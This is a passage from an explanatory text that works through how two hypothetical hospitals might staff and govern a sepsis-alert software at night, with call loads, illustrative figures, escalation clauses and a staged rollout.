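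The tactics made the calls easier but could delay treatment. If Hospital A's nurses saved up their calls and made them every three hours, a patient would wait 90 minutes on average before a doctor heard about the alert. That would use up most of the 1.9 hours' warning typical at Emory. One Duke nurse described waits of an hour or two when doctors were busy with other patients. The interviews reveal delays that the official workflow doesn't show, though they cover only one hospital and four of the 15 interviewees had helped develop the system.

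Duke later stopped requiring a call if the doctor had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment, and its records began to show which doctor to call first. Hospital A copies both changes. It also gives nurses written permission to call the critical care consultant if they still disagree with the ward doctor, so they don't have to win an argument with someone senior to them.

Hospital B's ward nurses know the night doctor but often can't reach them. A consultant at home can prescribe remotely, and the emergency department's doctor can come to the ward if nobody else answers. Ward nurses currently need a doctor's order for every blood test, so a standing order would give them new authority.

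### Testing the possible arrangements

Suppose local rules let nurses take blood under a standing order but allow only a prescriber to start antibiotics. Both hospitals then need a prescriber's approval for antibiotics, which leaves three arrangements to compare. The figures are again invented, and the monthly ones cover 30 nights.

| Arrangement | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Every alert goes to a doctor | Feasible, but 8 of 10 calls a night would be false alarms | Not feasible: it takes 100 minutes, and the doctor has 60 |
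| A nurse examines the patient and decides on blood tests | Feasible: it takes 120 of the nurses' 240 minutes and overlooks 3 of 60 flagged cases a month | Feasible, but overlooks 12 of 30 flagged cases a month |
| The software orders blood tests for everyone it flags | Feasible, but adds about 195 tests a month for little benefit | Feasible, and overlooks 3 of 30 flagged cases a month |

Hospital A chooses the second arrangement. In a test on past cases, its rapid-response nurses recognised 95% of the flagged patients who had sepsis and wrongly suspected it in 20% of those who didn't. At those rates, they would call doctors about 105 times a month, or 3.5 times a night, and more than half of the calls would be about real cases.

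The nurses' check would spare doctors 192 false alarms a month, but the nurses would overlook three cases of sepsis. By the break-even calculation, the check does more good than harm unless overlooking a case is more than 64 times as bad as a false alarm, which it may well be, since sepsis can kill within hours. Hospital A therefore keeps the check but requires a second look two hours after a nurse dismisses an alert.

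Hospital B's ward nurses have less experience of sepsis. They recognised 60% of the flagged cases by examination alone. When they also had the patient's level of lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in sepsis, they recognised 90% and wrongly suspected sepsis in 25% of the other patients. Hospital B chooses to test everyone the software flags. Each month, this means 120 blood tests for patients who don't have sepsis, but nine more real cases reach the doctor than with examination alone. The doctor gets 1.9 calls a night, which take 38 minutes in total.

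On Liu and Liu's scale, ordering blood tests is A1 in Hospital A, where a nurse decides on each one, and A3 in Hospital B, where the software orders them. Hospital B, which has fewer staff, gives the software more independence, but only over the action that does the least harm if the software is wrong.

Hospital B first has to check that the product's terms and device law allow automatic orders. Duke's team worked with regulatory officials to make sure Sepsis Watch counted as decision support, not as a diagnostic device. If automatic orders aren't allowed, Hospital B could require its nurses to test every flagged patient under the standing order. That would have much the same effect, so the hospital should monitor it as closely as an A3 action.

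### The rule for disagreement

Both hospitals adapt the disagreement table, so staff begin by looking for information the software lacked. In Hart's case, this would have meant checking the woman's kidney function before starting fluids. If the clinician still disagrees with the alert, staff examine the patient again within two hours, and in Hospital B they also repeat the lactate test. A patient who seems to be getting worse in the meantime goes straight to a doctor.

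The two hospitals need different rules for disagreements between staff because they have different people available. In Hospital A, a nurse who disagrees with the ward doctor can ask the consultant to see the patient. In Hospital B, the consultant is at home and has only the record and the nurse's description, so the nurse has to phone with the latest blood pressure, breathing rate and lactate.

### The two agreements

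These are the clauses that matter most at night. The full agreements would also cover matters such as software versions, records and expiry dates.

| Clause | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| First response | A rapid-response nurse examines the patient within 25 minutes | A ward nurse takes blood and examines the patient within 20 minutes |
| Blood tests | The nurse decides, under a standing order | The software orders them, except for patients receiving only comfort care; the nurse can cancel them |
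| Call to a doctor | If the nurse suspects sepsis, one patient per call | If lactate is high or the nurse is worried |
| Antibiotics | The ward doctor or critical care consultant approves them | The night doctor approves them, or the consultant does so remotely |
| Nobody answers | After 10 minutes, the nurse calls the critical care consultant | After 15 minutes, the nurse calls the consultant at home; after 10 more, the emergency department's doctor |
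| Nurse dismisses the alert | Second look within two hours | Second look and repeat lactate within two hours |
| Patient looks ill without an alert | Same steps as for a flagged patient | Same steps, but the nurse starts the blood tests under a standing order |

Neither hospital treats an unanswered call as approval for antibiotics. This clause will apply often in Hospital B, where the doctor has time for three calls a night. If calls arrive independently at an average of 1.9 a night, about one night in eight will bring four or more. The consultants have to agree in advance to being woken about four times a month for this reason alone.

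The slowest route in Hospital B takes 55 minutes: 20 for the nurse, 10 for the lactate result and 25 for two unanswered calls. The nurse-led team in *Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock* made a first assessment within 5 minutes of the alert and had its core members at the bedside within 15. Hospital B can't match that, but 55 minutes is still shorter than the median warning of about two hours that Tuttle and colleagues found. Half of their correctly flagged patients had less warning than that, so staff should treat the time limits as maximums.

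### Introducing it in stages

Both hospitals first run the software without showing anyone the alerts, as Duke did for three months. Duke's clinical leaders also reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold. Hospital A then starts with one ward, where rapid-response nurses and doctors work some shifts together so that they know each other when they talk by phone.

In Hospital B, a nurse confirms every blood test for the first 150 alerts, which takes about a month of nights. If none of the orders is inappropriate, the software can begin to order tests itself. Even then, the true rate of inappropriate orders could plausibly be as high as 2%, or about three a month. That rate is tolerable for blood tests but wouldn't be for drugs.

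Neither hospital plans to let the software start antibiotics at any stage. If it did so for every flagged patient, Hospital A would give antibiotics to 240 people a month who don't have sepsis, since two in ten flagged patients have it. Both hospitals track how many patients without sepsis get antibiotics after an alert, because a hospital can shorten its time to treatment by treating too many people.

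### When one fact changes

Suppose an update doubles the number of alerts in Hospital B without finding any more cases. The software now flags ten patients a night, and nine of them don't have sepsis. The doctor gets about 3.2 calls a night, which take 63 minutes when only 60 are free. The share of nights with four or more calls rises from one in eight to almost four in ten.

The clause on antibiotics can stay, but the clause on blood tests has to change. The software should lose permission to order blood tests until the hospital has set a new threshold and retested the software. Until then, nurses examine flagged patients and decide on blood tests themselves, although they will miss more cases. The clause on unanswered calls also needs a limit. For example, it could require a second doctor on duty if the consultant is woken more than twice in a week. Otherwise the consultant at home gradually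 becomes the second night doctor without anyone having agreed to it.

If Hospital A kept its usual number of alerts but cut the rapid-response team from two nurses to one, the remaining nurse would have 120 free minutes, enough for exactly ten alerts. The software would flag more than ten patients on about four nights in ten, so the clauses on first response and blood tests would both have to change.

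Hospital A could adopt Hospital B's arrangement, in which blood tests are automatic and ward nurses examine patients first. The rapid-response nurse would then see only the patients who still caused concern. But the 90% recognition rate is for Hospital B's nurses, so Hospital A would have to train and test its own before relying on them. If Hospital A kept the 25-minute rule instead, its rapid-response nurse would have to leave patients known to be very ill in order to check false alarms. An intensive care nurse in California described much the same problem to Scientific American. He estimated that about half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false, but hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate every one.
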